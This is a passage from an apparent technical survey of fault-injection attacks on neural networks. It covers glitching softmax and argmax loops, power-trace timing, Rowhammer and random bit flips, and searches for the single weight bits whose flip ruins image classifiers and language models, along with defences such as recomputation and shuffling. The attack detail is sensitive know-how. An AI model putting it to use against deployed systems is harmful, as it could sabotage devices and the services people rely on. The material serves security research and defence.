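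Stopping the softmax loop early gives the attacker only limited control over the wrong answer. If the loop ends after the first class, the answer is always class 0. If it ends later, the network chooses the most likely of the classes it has already processed. In the 2024 experiments, a clock glitch in the fourth pass left only "0" to "3" available, so the network misclassified every digit from "4" up, but the attacker could not force it to answer "3". A voltage glitch at the same point succeeded 81.52% of the time, though voltage glitches in general made the chip stop responding more often than clock glitches did.

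### Finding the right moment

These attacks depend on hitting one branch instruction near the end of the run. In many laboratory experiments, the chip sends a signal when the target calculation begins, which Lee and colleagues consider unrealistic. They and Fukuda and colleagues instead used the chip's power consumption to time the glitch. The attacker first records the power pattern that the chip produces just before the target instruction. During the attack, equipment compares the live signal with this recording, adds up the differences and triggers the glitch when the total is small enough. Delays earlier in the run therefore no longer matter, which answers the objection about variable timing.

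The matching can set off the glitch too soon if another part of the power signal closely resembles the recording. In *Practical Fault Attacks on DNN Model Using Slope-based SAD Pattern Matching*, An, Kim and colleagues (2025) glitched softmax in a convolutional network and measured an attack precision of 66.81% with the ordinary method. The precision rose to 96.92% when they also compared whether the signal and the recording were rising or falling.

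### Making argmax skip a class

Many small devices skip softmax and use argmax directly on the logits. A simple argmax program checks the classes one by one and stores the highest score so far. With the logits from the earlier example, it stores the score of 4.0 for "3" and keeps it, because the scores for "5" (1.0) and "8" (2.5) are lower.

Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025), in *Precision Strike*, injected a single clock glitch during one of these comparisons. Their convolutional network classified MNIST digits on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The glitch made the network skip a class they had chosen. If it skips "3" in the example, "5" takes the lead and then loses it to "8", so the network outputs "8", which has the second-highest score. Skipping "3" doesn't change the output for pictures of other digits that the network classifies correctly, because "3"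 would have lost anyway. An attacker could therefore glitch every run at the same point without knowing which picture comes next.

The attack succeeded for 80% to 87% of the pictures in the chosen class and caused no errors in the other classes. Malik and colleagues also report that the model's accuracy fell from 94.7% to an average of between 7.7% and 14.7%. These lower figures almost certainly refer to the attacked class, because they equal 94.7% minus 87 and 80 points. If the ten classes were equally common, errors in one class would lower the overall accuracy by only 8 to 8.7 points, to about 86%.

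Malik and colleagues could choose which class the network would misclassify, but not which wrong answer it would give. In *Shuffled-ArgMax*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) redirected the answer to a class they had selected. They attacked argmax on a 32-bit microcontroller running an MNIST network, and found that the chip's power consumption revealed each pass through the loop and each moment when a new class took the lead. They used this to time voltage faults at two points in the run. Two faults are presumably useful because the attacker has to put the chosen class in the lead and then stop a higher-scoring class from overtaking it. The attack could produce every wrong digit and had a success rate of 56.92%.

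This is less reliable than forcing class 0 through softmax, but it comes closer to the result proposed in 2018 and does not require the attacker to flip a particular bit in a logit.

### How easily a program can detect the fault

The decision step is short enough for a program to check at little cost. Lee and colleagues made softmax count its passes and verify that the final probabilities add up to 1. For this to work, the second loop has to calculate the exponentials again. Suppose the first loop stops after "3" in the three-class example, so that the sum contains only e^4. The probabilities then add up to

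(e^4 + e^1 + e^2.5) / e^4 ≈ 1.27

and the program halts. In 10,000 attacked runs on the fully connected network, the checks detected 9,256 faults. Most of the other runs gave the right answer, and only 0.25% of all the pictures ended up misclassified, which the researchers attribute to the network's ordinary mistakes. Softmax took 89% longer, but it accounts for so little of the whole run that the delay hardly matters. An attacker can still stop the device from answering.

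Other defences try to disrupt the attacker's timing. Fukuda and colleagues started the running sum from a random number so that the power signal would no longer match the recording. Wu and colleagues shuffled the order in which argmax checks the classes, counted the passes and verified the decision a second time, which cut the success rate of their own attack to zero.

The clock glitch on the output layer's sums, described in the previous section, also relies on a fixed order. Ordoñez and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing DNN Accelerator Integrity via Selective and Permuted Recomputation*, shuffled the groups of classes and recalculated any group with suspiciously high scores. This restored 90% to 95% of the original accuracy and added less than 1.61% to the running time.

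### Knowing the code instead of the weights

None of these attackers needs the network's weights, and the softmax and argmax attacks don't depend on its hidden layers either. The 2018 advice was meant for such an attacker. The decision step is a better target than the last hidden layer if the attacker can reach it, because one fault there can overturn even a very confident answer.

But the attacker has to know the code or the circuit well. To end a loop after class 0, the attacker must find the right branch in the compiled program, and Lee and colleagues note that each model and program needs a detailed search beforehand. The attacker also has to know how the classes are numbered, which may be easy to learn by watching the device's answers. A different softmax routine may not have the same weak point. Hommes and colleagues note that the earlier microcontroller attacks used code not intended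 for commercial products. Wu and colleagues partly address this by preparing their network with X-CUBE-AI, a tool the chip's manufacturer provides to customers.

Attacks on FPGAs assume even more about the attacker. Hommes and colleagues point out that the attackers in these experiments have access to the hardware design and can alter the chip's internal clock. Ordoñez and Yang justify this by assuming that the attacker shares the hardware or can reach it through an interface. The microcontroller attacks instead require physical access to the device's clock or power supply. In either case, the attacker has to repeat the fault for every picture.

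Every softmax and argmax result here comes from a problem with two or ten classes, mostly MNIST digits. Testing only small problems matters less here than it would for hidden-layer faults, because a larger network doesn't make the decision step harder to disturb. A bigger uncertainty is whether larger chips run the decision step as a simple loop. A processor that handles many classes at once may have no single branch to skip. Handling classes together can also limit the attacker's control, which is why Ordoñez and Yang's glitch could favour only a group of classes.

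## Simulations with random faults

On a real chip, the equipment and the program limit where a fault can land, so few experiments have put the same fault into every layer. In a simulation, researchers can put a fault anywhere. They usually take a trained network, pick a neuron, weight or bit at random, change its value and count the wrong answers over a set of images. Repeating this thousands of times gives a failure rate for one kind of fault in one part of the network.

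### What random faults can and cannot measure

Random faults are a fair model of an attacker who cannot choose which bits to corrupt. An electromagnetic pulse corrupts whatever lies under the coil, and a Rowhammer attacker can flip bits only in memory cells that happen to be weak. Such an attacker also doesn't need to know the network's weights, because they couldn't use them to pick targets.

Random faults also give researchers a baseline for judging targeted attacks. If ten chosen flips ruin a network, the network may simply be fragile, so researchers also need to test ten random flips to see whether the choice mattered. In the *Lightning* experiments on a graphics card, random faults lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points, while chosen faults lowered it by more than 60.

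The main objection is that an average can hide a few critical bits. Suppose a researcher flips 3,000 random bits, one at a time, and none does any harm. By the usual 95% confidence limit, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, so a network with 93 million bits could have up to 93,000 harmful ones. A blind attacker would rarely hit any of them, but an attacker who can find and flip a chosen bit needs very few. Random tests can therefore show that a blind attack is unlikely to work, but not that the network is safe from a targeted one.

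Studies also differ in how they choose random faults. Drawing from all the weights in a network puts most faults in the largest layers, while drawing a layer first and then a weight inside it gives every layer an equal chance. Some studies put the same number of faults in each layer, and others make the number proportional to the layer's size. This choice can reverse the ranking of layers when one is thirty times as wide as another.

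Real faults are also less random than simulated ones. Rowhammer tends to flip the same weak cells each time, and in the 2026 memory experiment the pulse always did most of its damage in the first half of the chip. An average over random simulated faults describes an attacker's chances on an unfamiliar device, but an attack that has failed once on a device will probably fail there again.

### The 2018 simulation

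Breier and colleagues simulated their laser-induced faults in larger networks. They trained 24 networks on MNIST digits, eight for each of the three activation functions, and varied only the width of the fourth hidden layer, from 15 to 80 neurons. Without faults, the networks classified between 96.6% and 98.3% of the test images correctly. They then faulted 5 or 15 random neurons in the fourth hidden layer and counted the misclassifications among 800 random inputs. As on the chip, a fault made a ReLU neuron output 0, a sigmoid neuron output 1 − y instead of y, and a tanh neuron output −y instead of y.

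The success rate fell as the layer got wider. From these results, Breier and colleagues concluded that to succeed more than half the time, an attacker must fault at least half of the layer's neurons for sigmoid and tanh, and three quarters for ReLU.

These thresholds are rougher than they sound, because the simulation covered only certain shares of the layer:

| Neurons in the fourth layer | Share hit by 5 faults | Share hit by 15 faults |
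|---|---|---|
| 15 | 33% | 100% |
| 20 | 25% | 75% |
| 30 | 17% | 50% |
| 40 | 13% | 38% |
| 50 | 10% | 30% |
| 60 | 8% | 25% |
| 70 | 7% | 21% |
| 80 | 6% | 19% |

No simulated network had between 38% and 50% of its neurons faulted, or between 50% and 75%, so the true threshold could be anywhere from about 50% to 75% for ReLU and from about 38% to 50% for sigmoid and tanh.

The thresholds also apply only to a narrow last hidden layer, because the simulation put no faults in the first three hidden layers, which were 6 to 33 times as wide.

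### Why reversing a neuron does more harm than silencing it

Breier and colleagues did not explain why ReLU needed more faults, but a short calculation accounts for most of the difference. As before, the gap between the correct class and a rival is the sum of d × h over the neurons in the last hidden layer. We ignore the biases and assume that an attacker faults a random share p of these neurons.

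A faulted ReLU neuron contributes nothing, so on average the gap shrinks to

(1 − p) × gap

A faulted tanh neuron contributes the same amount as before with the opposite sign. The healthy neurons supply (1 − p) × gap on average and the faulted ones −p × gap, which gives

(1 − 2p) × gap

When half the neurons are faulted, the ReLU network keeps half its gap on average, while the tanh network's average gap is zero. When more than half are faulted, the average tanh gap reverses in the rival's favour. The average ReLU gap never reverses, and it reaches zero only when every neuron is silent. The output then depends only on the biases, so the network gives the same answer for every picture.

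Sigmoid looks different, because 1 − y is not −y. But every sigmoid output can be written as one half plus a remainder u:

y = 1/2 + u

1 − y = 1/2 − u

The sigmoid function can be written as sigmoid(z) = 1/2 + 1/2 × tanh(z/2). The fault reverses the sign of the tanh term and leaves the constant 1/2 unchanged. These constants contribute the same amount to each logit with or without the fault, so they act like a bias. A sigmoid layer is thus a tanh layer with an extra bias, which fits the similar curves that Breier and colleagues found for the two functions.

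The averages don't explain why a ReLU network fails at all before every neuron is silent. That depends on which neurons survive. Take three neurons that contribute 2.0, −0.5 and 0.2 to a gap of 1.7, and fault two of them:

| Faulted neurons | Gap if they fall silent (ReLU) | Gap if they reverse (tanh) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| First and third | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| Second and third | 2.0 | 2.3 |
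| Average | 0.57 | −0.57 |

Silencing two neurons changes the answer in one case out of three, although the average gap stays positive, and reversing them changes it in two out of three. A ten-class network also makes an error if any one of the nine wrong classes scores higher than the correct one. When half the neurons of a tanh layer are faulty, all ten classes have the same average score, so the network should be right only about one time in ten. The attack's success rate should therefore pass 50% somewhat before half the neurons are faulty, which agrees with the range of 38% to half in the table of shares.

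In this calculation, the number of faults matters only as a share of the layer's neurons. Covering half of a layer takes 15 faults if it has 30 neurons and 250 if it has 500. The formula applies only to the last hidden layer, where errors go directly into the logits. Still, an attacker with a fixed number of faults has a reason to prefer a narrow layer at any depth, and in the 2018 network the narrow layer was also the last hidden layer.

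### Searching for better neurons

Hou, Breier and colleagues followed up the laser work in *Experimental Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Resistance Against Fault Injection Attacks* (2019), which compares several attack strategies using the same kinds of faults. In 2021 they extended the study with a more powerful attacker, who uses a genetic algorithm to search for the best places to put the faults.

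A genetic algorithm starts with a batch of random guesses, which here are sets of neurons to fault. It tests each set, keeps the ones that cause the most misclassifications, combines and slightly alters them to make a new batch, and repeats. The attacker needs a shortcut like this because the number of possible sets grows so fast with the size of the set. In a layer of 50 neurons, there are about 2.1 million possible sets of 5 and 2.25 trillion sets of 15.

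For a single picture, an attacker who knows the weights and activations of the last hidden layer doesn't need the search. The best neurons to silence are those that contribute most to the gap, and sorting them takes almost no time. A search is more useful when one set of faults has to work on many pictures, or when the faults are in an earlier layer where no simple formula gives their effect.

Testing a set of faults means running the network, or a good copy of it, with those faults in place, so an attacker who does this is different from the one considered in 2018. Random faults show what an uninformed attacker can expect, and the genetic search suggests how much better an informed attacker could do with the same number of faults.

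### The same kind of fault in every layer

Liu, Wang and Chang (2020), in *Vulnerability analysis on noise-injection based hardware attack on deep neural networks*, injected noise into each layer of ten well-known image classifiers. In the older designs, AlexNet and the VGG networks, the last convolutional layer was the most vulnerable. In the newer Inception, ResNet and DenseNet families, adding noise to as little as 0.1% of a layer's values, or to one value per channel (feature map), could change the classification, and over 65% of the layers had this weakness.

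The older networks partly support the 2018 advice. Their weakest layer was late but not the last hidden layer, because AlexNet and the VGG networks have fully connected layers after the convolutions. The advice matters less for the newer networks, since an attacker could choose almost any of the vulnerable layers. The result shows that a small disturbance in those layers can change the network's answer, but it doesn't show that a random disturbance usually will.

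Reliability engineers have run similar tests because high-energy particles occasionally flip bits in chips, and the makers of self-driving cars, for instance, need to know how often this leads to a wrong answer. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) note that earlier work mostly measured how often a device fails. They instead measured a network's accuracy once a transient error has occurred, which is closer to what an attacker wants to know, because the attacker causes the error.

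Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) ran the most detailed of the early campaigns, reported in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, the original study behind their 2025 article. They simulated an accelerator running four image classifiers and flipped bits in its latches, the small storage cells between the multipliers and adders. They injected 3,000 random faults into each latch, one per run, and counted how often the top answer changed.

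Their later article attributes the low risk in the first layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet to normalisation. The 2017 study also found that, in all three classifiers with fully connected layers at the end of the network, faults in those layers were more likely to change the answer. ConvNet shows this most clearly because it has no normalisation. The risk was about the same in its three convolutional layers and higher in its two fully connected ones. Li and colleagues say this is because fully connected layers can directly change the ranking of the classes, and because an error in one spreads to every neuron of the next at once. The risk did not rise in this way in the fourth network, NiN, which has 12 convolutional layers and no fully connected ones.

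This result may have as much to do with the type of layer as with its position, so it is weaker support for attacking late layers than it looks. Because the fully connected layers always come last in these networks, the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Li and colleagues also measured how far errors spread in AlexNet by comparing the values at the end of the network with the correct ones, bit by bit. The propagation rate was 19.4% for faults in the first layer and 1.6% for faults in the fifth. Early errors therefore spread more widely, but they were less likely to change the answer. On average, only about 5.5% of the errors that reached the last layer affected the final ranking. The researchers concluded that the size of the wrong values matters more than how many there are.

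The two studies disagree about AlexNet. Liu, Wang and Chang found that the last convolutional layer is the weakest, while Li and colleagues found that the fully connected layers after it are. The number of values disturbed may explain the difference. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has about 43,000 activations, and its first fully connected layer has 4,096. If Liu, Wang and Chang scaled the noise to the size of the layer here too, they disturbed about ten times as many values in the convolutional layer. Li and colleagues flipped one bit per run, whichever layer they were testing.

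Within one network, some layers tolerate over two thousand times as many faults as others, and activations can be up to 50 times as resilient as weights. The weakest layers vary in position from network to network, as also seen in the 2026 tests of five convolutional networks and several language models described earlier.

### Random flips in stored weights

A fault in a stored weight affects every later picture, so a single random bit flip can be enough to do serious damage. To measure how likely this is, Hong and colleagues flipped every bit of every weight in eight MNIST networks, one at a time, and tested the most important bits in eleven larger networks. In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights had at least one bit whose flip removed more than a tenth of the accuracy. Doubling the width of the layers barely changed this share.

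The share of vulnerable weights is close to one half because the damage depends on the weight's sign. The dangerous flip multiplies a weight by 2^128. If the weight is positive, its neuron outputs an enormous value that outweighs all the others. If it is negative, the neuron's sum becomes enormously negative, ReLU sets it to zero, and the network loses only one neuron. The result from the nineteenth network confirms this explanation, since it used PReLU, a variant of ReLU that lets negative values through, and 99% of its weights were vulnerable.

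In LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, negative weights were also vulnerable in the first and last layers. The last layer has no ReLU after it, so a huge negative value feeds directly into a logit and the network stops predicting that class. This lowers accuracy by about a tenth with ten classes, which is close to the threshold that Hong and colleagues used, but would lower it by only about a thousandth with 1,000 classes. A huge positive value is far worse because the network then predicts the same class almost every time. So even within the output layer, the sign of the weight can matter more than the layer's position.

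A blind attacker also has to hit the right bit, which lowers the chance of success to the 1.3% per flip mentioned earlier for VGG16. If flips land independently, 53 of them give a 50% chance of at least one success. Most single flips do nothing and a few remove almost all accuracy, so the average damage per flip describes neither outcome well.

Hong and colleagues then simulated blind Rowhammer attacks on VGG16, using recorded flips from 12 memory setups. They ran 25 attacks on each setup and limited each attack to 300 attempts at hammering a row. On average, 15.6 of the 25 attacks succeeded. On the most vulnerable memory, 24 succeeded. On another, only one did, with a single flip that removed over 99% of the accuracy. The program crashed in 6 of the 300 attacks.

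Those memory chips are now a poor guide to what an attacker can do. VGG16 takes up about 0.55 gigabytes in 32-bit format. At the lowest density that *GPUThor* reported in September 2026, 72,000 flips per gigabyte, that memory would contain about 40,000 cells that can flip. An attacker who could trigger even a small fraction of them in the weights would hardly need to choose which bits to flip.

Networks with integer weights are much less sensitive to random bit flips. In an 8-bit version of LeNet-5, Hong and colleagues found no weight where a bit flip reduced accuracy by more than a tenth, compared with 49% of the weights in the floating-point version. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. About 12 of those flips should have hit the top bit of a weight, where they do the most damage.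 That is nearly as many as the 13 chosen flips that reduced the same network to guessing, so the attacker also had to pick the right weights.

### When the bit matters more than the layer

Galil and colleagues flipped random sign bits in 48 ImageNet classifiers as a control for their targeted attack. Even 100,000 flips did not consistently reduce the accuracy of many of the networks, but they list 16 that lost at least half their accuracy. A fixed count is hard to interpret because 100,000 weights are about 0.4% of a ResNet-50 but about 3% of the much smaller MobileNet-V2.

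They repeated the control on three language models, with random flips in the first five blocks and a test of 50 mathematics questions:

| Model | Accuracy before | Random sign flips | Accuracy after | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 27 | 70% | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 100 | 80% | 3 |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 100 | 92% | 1 |

With so few questions, a loss of one or even three could be due to chance. Galil and colleagues suggest that random flips may harm language models more than image classifiers, because language models write one word at a time and a small error can affect everything that follows.

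A single random flip of the highest exponent bit in the same five blocks cut Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%. This did far more damage than 27 sign flips had, although the attacker knew no more about the model and aimed no better within those blocks. A different random exponent flip might have done little damage, since only about half of the weights in image classifiers are vulnerable to one.

Flipping a weight's highest exponent bit can cause a much larger error than flipping its sign, which is why it can hardly matter which layer is hit. Flipping the sign of a weight of 0.15625 changes it by about 0.3, an error that would become negligible after a few layers that each halved it. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns the same weight into 1.25 × 2^125. If every layer halved this error, it would take 125 layers to bring it down to 1.25. Few networks are that deep, so such an error in almost any layer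 will overwhelm the output unless something removes it, as ReLU does with negative values.

Flipping the lowest bits has no effect in any layer. In the floating-point networks that Li and colleagues examined, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the answer.

Li and colleagues also varied the number format while keeping the network and the faults the same. Three of their formats were fixed-point, meaning a set number of bits hold the whole part of the number and the rest hold the fraction. The table includes the two that use 32 bits.

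| Format used for AlexNet | Largest value | Faults that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit fixed point, 21 bits for the whole part | about 2 million | 7.19% |
| 32-bit floating point | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.38% |
| 32-bit fixed point, 5 bits for the whole part | about 32 | about 0.03% |

The two 32-bit fixed-point formats differ by a factor of 240, although the layers, weights and number of bits are the same. AlexNet's correct values never exceeded 700 in size, so a format that reaches 2 million mostly adds room for errors. Floating point reaches much higher still, but only a few of its 32 bits can cause a large error. The fixed-point format with the larger range has 21 bits for the whole-number part, and many of them can cause one.

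Some apparent differences between layers also come from the number format. Hong and colleagues tested a version of LeNet-5 in which nearly all the weights were either −1 or 1. Only 1% of the weights were vulnerable, and most of these were in the first convolutional layer (150) and the last layer (420). However, the first layer had kept its ordinary weights, and in the standard LeNet-5 that layer has exactly 150 weights. Its vulnerability may therefore come from how the chip stores its weights rather than from its position, so the result doesn't necessarily show that both ends of a network are fragile.

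## Searches with known weights: where the most damaging bits lie

An attacker who has the weights can search a copy of the network for the bits that do the most damage when flipped. Trying every combination is impossible. An 8-bit ResNet-18 stores its weights in 93.5 million bits, which form more than four quadrillion pairs alone. Every practical search takes shortcuts, which affect where the chosen bits lie.

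### Progressive bit search

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced a method that later studies still use as a baseline. The method uses the loss, which measures how wrong a network's answers are, and the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each weight. When the slope is steep, a small change in the weight changes the loss a lot.

A bit has a slope too. An 8-bit integer q consists of the bits b₇ to b₀:

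q = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + 2b₁ + b₀

The slope for a bit is therefore the slope for its weight, multiplied by the scale factor and by the bit's value in this sum. Within any one weight, the top bit has the steepest slope. The search then goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of images through the network and calculate the slope for every bit.
2. In each layer, flip the bit with the steepest slope, provided the flip should raise the loss. Measure the new loss and flip the bit back.
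3. Compare the layers, and permanently flip the bit that raised the loss most.
4. Repeat with the damaged network.

The method uses the slopes only to pick which bit to try in each layer. It then chooses between layers by the measured loss, so it has no built-in bias toward either end of the network. The attacker needs some images but not their correct labels, because the undamaged network's own answers can serve as labels.

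Thirteen flips took ResNet-18 from 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 each needed 11 flips, and AlexNet needed 17. These are medians of five trials that used 256 images for the search. A batch of 16 images also worked, though less well.

Rakin, He and Fan note that flips in ResNets tended to spread evenly across the layers, though they don't list the layers of the 13 bits in ResNet-18. The flips were less evenly spread in VGG16, which has no residual connections. Nine of the 15 flips needed to reduce it to guessing on CIFAR-10 were in the first six of its 16 layers. Those six layers hold less than a tenth of the weights.

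The researchers then attacked one layer of VGG16 at a time:

| Layer open to attack | Flips | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 20 | 10.06% |
| Last fully connected layer | 20 | 84.61% |

They suggest that an error from an early layer grows as it passes through later layers, but add that this explanation may be too simple for other architectures. Layer size may also have contributed to the result. The first layer of VGG16 has only 1,728 weights, so 20 flips changed more than 1% of them, and the last layer is at least three times as large.

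### Estimating the damage from a weight's size

Galil and colleagues designed their attack, Deep Neural Lesion, to work without images and without running the network. It flips the signs of a few stored weights. They chose which weights to flip using an approximation that other researchers had long used for pruning, the removal of weights that a network can do without.

If a weight θ changes by a small amount Δθ, the loss changes by about

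g × Δθ + ½ × H × (Δθ)²

where g is the slope of the loss and H is its curvature, meaning how quickly the slope itself changes. Training stops near a low point of the loss, where the slope is close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes. Flipping the sign turns θ into −θ, a change of −2θ. Putting this into the second term gives

½ × H × (−2θ)² = 2θ²H

With the same curvature, flipping a weight of 0.5 should therefore raise the loss 25 times as much as flipping a weight of 0.1.

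Progressive bit search relies on the slopes that this estimate leaves out. Both approaches can work because the slopes average nearly zero over the whole training set but not over a small batch of images, and a ranking depends only on their relative sizes.

The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and a flip that ruins a network is a large one. It also treats each weight separately, although two flips can cancel each other out. An attacker who never runs the network cannot measure H. Galil and colleagues assume that H is roughly constant within a layer, in which case the best weight to flip is the largest one.

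That assumption covers only weights in the same layer. If the curvature differs between layers, a smaller weight in one layer can matter more than a larger weight in another, so the formula does not favour early layers. Galil and colleagues chose early layers based on their experiments, and offer the Lipschitz bound discussed earlier only as motivation.

### Early and late layers in ShuffleNetV2

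In most of the image classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, the largest weights were in the early layers. ShuffleNetV2, a small classifier designed for phones, has its largest weights in later layers, so they could use it to separate the effects of a weight's size and position. They restricted the attack to different parts of the network and flipped the largest weights there. The table gives the relative accuracy drop.

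| Layers open to attack | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 59.5% | 53.7% | 82.4% | 88.5% |
| First 2 or first 5 (same results) | 93.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| First 10 | 93.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| First 100 | 0.19% | 0.24% | 0.42% | 0.48% |
| All | 0.13% | 0.15% | 0.24% | 0.39% |
| Last 10 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Last 5 | 0.03% | 0.19% | 0.46% | 1.14% |

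Flipping one bit in the first ten layers cut the network's accuracy from about 69% to about 4%, while flipping one in the last ten had almost no effect. For an attacker who can read the weights and flip a chosen bit, this is the clearest evidence against the 2018 advice.

A single weight accounts for much of the damage. It is almost certainly in the second layer, because the first bit flip did exactly the same damage whether the attacker could change the first two, five or ten layers, but less when the attacker could change only the first layer.

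The results for the late layers are less conclusive than they look. Five flips removed 1.14% of the accuracy when the attack was limited to the last five layers, but only 0.17% when it could target any of the last ten. The last ten layers include the last five, so the best attack on the ten must do at least as much damage as the best attack on the five. The largest weights in the last ten layers were therefore not the most harmful ones, and a search that measured the loss might have found more damaging bits there.

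The attack also worked on most of the 48 ImageNet classifiers tested, and ten flips usually removed more than 60% of the accuracy. Some classifiers held up better, including ResNet-152, which lost 32%, and EfficientNet-B5, which lost 22%. The figures for ResNet-50 conflict: one table lists a loss of 51.9% after ten flips and another lists 99.7%.

A second version of the attack runs the network once on random noise and adds the slopes from that run to the score. It removed 99.4% of ResNet-50's accuracy with one bit flip, compared with the 11 that progressive bit search needed in 2019.

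### How one flip can ruin an edge detector

Galil and colleagues trace the damage in early layers to the edge-detecting filters described earlier. A standard filter for horizontal edges has the weights 1, 2, 1 in its top row, zeros in the middle and −1, −2, −1 in the bottom row. Suppose that bright pixels have the value 1 and dark pixels 0, and that a bit flip turns the −2 into 2.

| Patch of the picture | Output before | Output after |
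|---|---|---|
| Evenly bright | 0 | 4 |
| Bright above, dark below | 4 | 4 |
| Dark above, bright below | −4 | 0 |

The damaged filter gives the same output for an evenly bright patch as for an edge. Large parts of most pictures are fairly even, so false edges appear all over the feature map.

Flipping the 2 in the top row as well brings the output for an evenly bright patch back to 0. The same thing happens in real networks. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips removed 81.3% of the accuracy. Adding a third flip to a filter that already had one reduced the accuracy loss to 47.0%, while adding it to a different filter raised the loss to 94.0%. The attack therefore changes at most one weight in each convolutional filter.

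The mechanism is plausible but doesn't fully explain the ShuffleNetV2 results. Simple edge detectors are most common in the first layer, which should make it the best target, but targeting it alone was less effective than targeting the first two layers together.

### Language models that break the rule

A language model is a stack of similar blocks, each with an attention step and a feed-forward network that processes each word separately. Galil and colleagues attacked the three language models from their random-flip tests, at first allowing flips only in the first five blocks and then in any block. The table gives the number of flips and the share of the original accuracy they removed.

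| Model | Blocks open to attack | Chosen by size alone | Chosen with one run on random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | first five | 2 flips, 100% | 4 flips, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | all | 7 flips, 100% | under 90% even with 100 flips |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | first five | 32 flips, 100% | 17 flips, 100% |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | all | 87 flips, 93.2% | under 90% even with 100 flips |
| Qwen3-4B | first five | 30 flips, 2.3% | 28 flips, 95.3% |
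| Qwen3-4B | all | 14 flips, 100% | 4 flips, 95.3% |

Searching more blocks cannot weaken an attack if the attacker ranks the weights correctly. It did weaken the attack in the first two models, so the score must have ranked some harmless weights in later blocks too highly. Restricting the attack to early blocks partly corrects for a crude score. But in Qwen3-4B the restriction excluded better targets, and four flips chosen from the whole model did as much damage as 28 in the first five blocks.

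Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 78% to 0% after two bit flips and then kept repeating the same sentence. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each block contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of them. The two flips were in different experts, one in layer 1 and one in layer 3.

Damage to experts the model uses only occasionally can still ruin every answer. In a related case, Galil and colleagues studied an exponent flip in one of the same two experts. The model used that expert for only about 4% of tokens, but some of those were in the question. The answer was gibberish from the first word, before any generated words had gone through the expert, probably because attention carried the corrupted values from the question into everything that followed.

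### One flip in a language model

In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for single flips that are enough to break a language model. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, ruled out flips that give a weight an extreme value. They considered only flips that keep the weight within the normal range of its layer, and scored each weight by

size of the slope × largest change that stays within the range

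They then tested the 100 highest-scoring flips one at a time. The seven models they attacked in 16-bit format had originally scored between 53% and 77% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options. In every one, a single flip cut accuracy to zero. Guessing would score 25%, so the models had presumably stopped giving valid answers.

The harmful flips were in different places in different models. In Llama-3.1-8B, many were in the second block, mostly in the down-projection, the last matrix of the feed-forward network. When Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix, they found 18 other harmful flips, mainly in the down-projection of the first block. In Gemma3-12B, the harmful flips clustered in blocks 11 to 17 of 48.

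Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, also cut Llama 3.2 3B from 61% to 3.2% on MMLU with one flip. Their aim was to locate faults, so they placed flips in blocks 3, 5, 9 and 12, then made each block's contribution to the model slightly stronger or weaker. The loss changed less when the fault was in a later block. This hints that early faults have more influence, but Karamat and colleagues report accuracy for only one flip in each model, so they don't compare the damage block by block.

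The choice of search method can matter more than the choice of blocks. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested 64 flips from each of five search methods, one at a time, on models with 8-bit weights. The table shows how many of each method's 64 flips removed at least a tenth of the model's MMLU accuracy.

| Search method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
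|---|---|---|---|
| Galil and colleagues, by size | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Galil and colleagues, with one run | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| Progressive bit search | 4 | 5 | 45 |
| AttentionBreaker | 64 | 0 | 63 |
| GDF | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The first two methods searched only the first five blocks, and most of their flips did little damage, so being in an early block is not enough to make a large weight critical. AttentionBreaker, which scores weights using real text, found harmful flips almost every time in two models and never in the third.

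The comparison is somewhat unfair to Galil and colleagues, who usually flipped several bits together. The number format may also have made their method less effective. Flipping the sign bit changes a large floating-point weight more than a small one, but flipping the top bit of an 8-bit integer changes any weight in a matrix by the same amount, so a large weight is no better a target than a small one. The format can't be the whole explanation, because Galil and colleagues also report that two or three flips ruined 8-bit image classifiers.

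Wang and colleagues don't break their results down by layer, and they left out the output head, so they can't say whether a flip there would be worse. But they found that an attacker may not need the target's exact weights. They flipped the same bits in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and were built on these language models. All 64 AttentionBreaker flips from Llama-2-7B cut accuracy by at least half in each of three such models, although the attacker had searched only the public language model.

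### Large inputs and critical weights

A weight's effect depends on the activation it multiplies as well as on the weight itself. If a flip changes a weight by Δw and its input is x, the neuron's sum changes by

x × Δw

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, traced several failures of a small language model, OPT-125M, to this product. They flipped about three in every 10,000 weight bits at random, and the model collapsed in 26 of 500 trials. When they replayed the flips from some of those trials one by one, they found single flips that could cause the collapse on their own. All the flips they traced were in weights that multiply the same activation, number 706. That activation reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A flip in one of these weights therefore causes an error at least 30 times as large as the same flip in a weight that multiplies an ordinary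 activation.

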